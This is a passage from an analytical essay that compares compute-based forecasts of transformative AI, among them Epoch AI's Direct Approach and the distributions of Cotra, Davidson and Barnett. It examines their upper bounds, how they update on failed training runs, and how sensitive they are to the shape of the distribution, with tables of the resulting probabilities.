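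The slowdown factor has a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude, which becomes 4.6 orders of magnitude in compute. Uncertainty about the required length of text likewise contributes 5.2 orders, and uncertainty about α and β contributes roughly another four. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about eight orders. About three quarters of the variance comes from the required length and the slowdown factor, although the method's main appeal is its use of measured scaling laws.

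### An upper bound is not a requirement

Barnett and Besiroglu present their method as a way to set an upper bound on the compute requirement. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post explaining the method, notes that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell from a person. Developers might therefore reach transformative AI with much less compute than they would need to train a perfect imitator.

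A distribution over such an upper bound describes uncertainty about how much compute one method would need. If that method works, the actual requirement can't be higher than the bound, as with evolution compute. The requirement is therefore at least as likely as the bound to fall below any given level of compute.

A distribution over the upper bound can differ greatly from a distribution over the actual requirement. Suppose a forecaster is certain that imitation would take exactly 10^35 FLOP. The distribution over the bound then puts no probability below 10^35, but the forecaster may still think that another method could succeed at 10^28. If runs up to 10^25 have failed and the forecaster has no other reason to favor any order of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^35, a log-uniform prior gives a 30% chance of success by 10^28. The bound sets the upper end of the distribution, but the forecaster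 still has to decide how to spread the probability below it.

Epoch AI calls its upper bound "soft", and a few months after the release it added a simple rule for converting the bound into an estimated requirement. The rule multiplies each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a bound of 10^32 becomes a requirement of 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. This is a smaller reduction than taking the median of a log-uniform prior between 10^25 and the bound, which would halve the distance. Epoch AI justifies the rule on the grounds that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if today's general approach to AI continues.

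The correction has two weaknesses. It moves the distribution closer to 10^25 without adding uncertainty about how much less compute the best method might need. A forecaster who was certain of a bound at 10^35 would become equally certain of a requirement at 10^32.1, and would still give no chance to success at 10^28. The correction also narrows the distribution, reducing its standard deviation from about eight orders of magnitude to just under six, when doubt about whether a better method exists should widen it.

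Barnett's overall view differed from the model's distribution. In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reader objected that the approach used upper-bound assumptions and then treated the result as a complete forecast. Barnett replied that his own distribution was centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If that is an ordinary log-normal, it puts only about 0.1% of its probability above 10^41 FLOP, so it gives almost no probability to needing much more computation than evolution used.

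The comments on the post explaining the method include a similar estimate, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP and a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 using 2022 algorithms. A log-uniform distribution between 10^25 and 10^40 would have its median at 10^32.5, the middle of that central range on a log scale.

### Two softer ways to count failure

When Epoch AI published its model, the largest training run had used about 10^25 FLOP. The model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate rises with the 0.3 power of the compute in use, so requirements up to 10^25 FLOP remain possible. When the largest run equals the requirement, T, the rate is one arrival a year, which gives a 63% chance of arrival within the first year. When the largest run is a tenth of T, the chance of arrival within a year is still 39%.

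Epoch AI represents the history of AI as eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. The chance of no success over that history is

exp(−[8(10^17/T)^0.3 + 2(10^23/T)^0.3 + (10^25/T)^0.3]).

The updated distribution comes from multiplying each possible requirement's original probability by this number and then rescaling. The table compares Cotra's cut with the share of its original probability that each requirement keeps before rescaling.

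| Requirement | Share kept under Cotra's cut | Share kept under Epoch AI's update |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 22% |
| 10^27 | 100% | 68% |
| 10^29 | 100% | 91% |
| 10^31 | 100% | 98% |

Cotra's rule allows for companies that could afford a larger run but hadn't yet tried one. Epoch AI's rule also allows for attempts that failed even though they used enough compute, so a second year of failure at the same level is further evidence of a higher requirement. For instance, a year of failure at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would reduce the probability of a 10^27 requirement to 44% of its previous value, before rescaling. This describes research better than a rule under which the first large enough run always succeeds. But the forecaster also has to choose a power for the update, and a smaller power would spread the effect of failure over much higher requirements.

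Epoch AI also had to correct how it treated the tail of its distribution. Until January 2024, it rescaled its results so that the probabilities of transformative AI arriving between 2023 and 2100 added up to 100%, which made the forecast conditional on arrival by 2100. The later version gives a 57% chance of arrival by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The old rescaling would raise the 2030 figure to 63%.

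### Does the shape matter by a factor of two?

Davidson claims in the Open Philanthropy report that his results depend mainly on his inputs rather than his family of distributions. The inputs are his initial view of how hard AGI is, his way of updating on failure, and his forecasts of how fast research and compute will grow. With these inputs fixed, he expects any other reasonable framework to change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. The only exception he can think of is a framework that treats the years from 2020 to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely to produce AGI, which he considers unreasonable for someone so uncertain.

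His models with several separate achievements support the claim. He compares requiring one achievement with requiring 100, keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same. Moving from one to 100 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9% when the single-achievement model starts at 1/300 a year, and from 1.5% to 2.9% when it starts at 1/1000. The second increase is only just within the limit.

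The log-uniform model gives 15% for conservative spending and 29% for aggressive spending. His model that treats a doubling of research effort as worth five doublings of compute gives 7% and 13%. The log-uniform figures are slightly more than twice as high, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of the distribution's shape alone, because the two models also start at different points and assume different things about the difficulty of AGI.

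The evolutionary anchor's 13% and 22% are well within a factor of two of the log-uniform's figures, but the anchor gives success by evolution compute a 50% chance, not 80%. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson explains that he did not use a figure such as 90% because he wanted a conservative hypothesis and his framework was "not well suited" to end-points. So his choice of shape affected one of the inputs that a fair comparison should hold fixed.

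The next table varies only the shape of the distribution, keeping the running example's start-point and the same compute forecasts. Each pair gives the chance of AGI by 2036 with conservative and aggressive spending, respectively.

| What the three priors share | Semi-informative | Log-uniform | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of success by 10^41 FLOP | 30%, 45% | 15%, 28% | 11%, 24% |
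| A median of 10^33.5 FLOP | 18%, 29% | 15%, 28% | 11%, 24% |

In the first row, the semi-informative prior's conservative figure is 2.7 times the log-normal's and about twice the log-uniform's, so the claim fails. In the second row, no figure is more than 1.6 times another in the same spending case, so the claim holds. The semi-informative prior's figures change because moving its median from 10^26 to 10^33.5 FLOP raises its tail mass from 20% to 38%. The other two priors satisfy both conditions, so their figures stay the same.

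Whether Davidson is right therefore depends on what someone means by keeping the same view of how hard AGI is. His claim holds for a forecaster who has a median in mind and wants a wide distribution around it, but not for one who is confident only about the end-point, because the distribution's shape then determines the median. The width also matters, since a log-normal with the same median but a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude gives 7% in the conservative case, less than half of the semi-informative prior's 18%.

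### The published distributions side by side

This comparison is rough because the models define their goals differently, and some use the algorithms of 2020 while others use those of 2023. Each row excludes requirements up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and gives the chance of success over the next 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold each year. The last column also assumes that algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, starting from the year whose algorithms each distribution uses. It treats each distribution as a forecast of compute adjusted for algorithmic progress, although the log-uniform may already allow for some of that progress.

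| Distribution | Median before striking out | Raw compute | Compute adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's mixture, approximated | 10^35.5 FLOP | 12% | 33% |
| Davidson's log-uniform | 10^33.5 | 15.5% | 30% |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, approximated | 10^31.5 | 22% | 45% |
| Barnett's own estimate | 10^32 | 19% | 56% |

The approximation for the Direct Approach is a log-normal with a standard deviation of 5.7 orders of magnitude. It includes the 5/7 correction but replaces Epoch AI's gradual update on failure with a simple strike-out.

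With raw compute, the highest figure is less than twice the lowest, although the medians are four orders of magnitude apart. A wide distribution has only a small share of its probability in any three orders of magnitude, so moving its centre changes the figure only modestly. Allowing for better algorithms raises every figure by at least as much as most of the differences between models. Barnett's estimate rises most because his distribution is narrow and the extra progress takes developers past its peak.

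Changing the growth forecasts doesn't remove the disagreement about how much compute transformative AI requires. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's figures for investment and algorithmic progress with forecasts by experts and experienced forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, but the tournament's forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance. The post concludes that these forecasters would probably reject the Direct Approach's assumptions.
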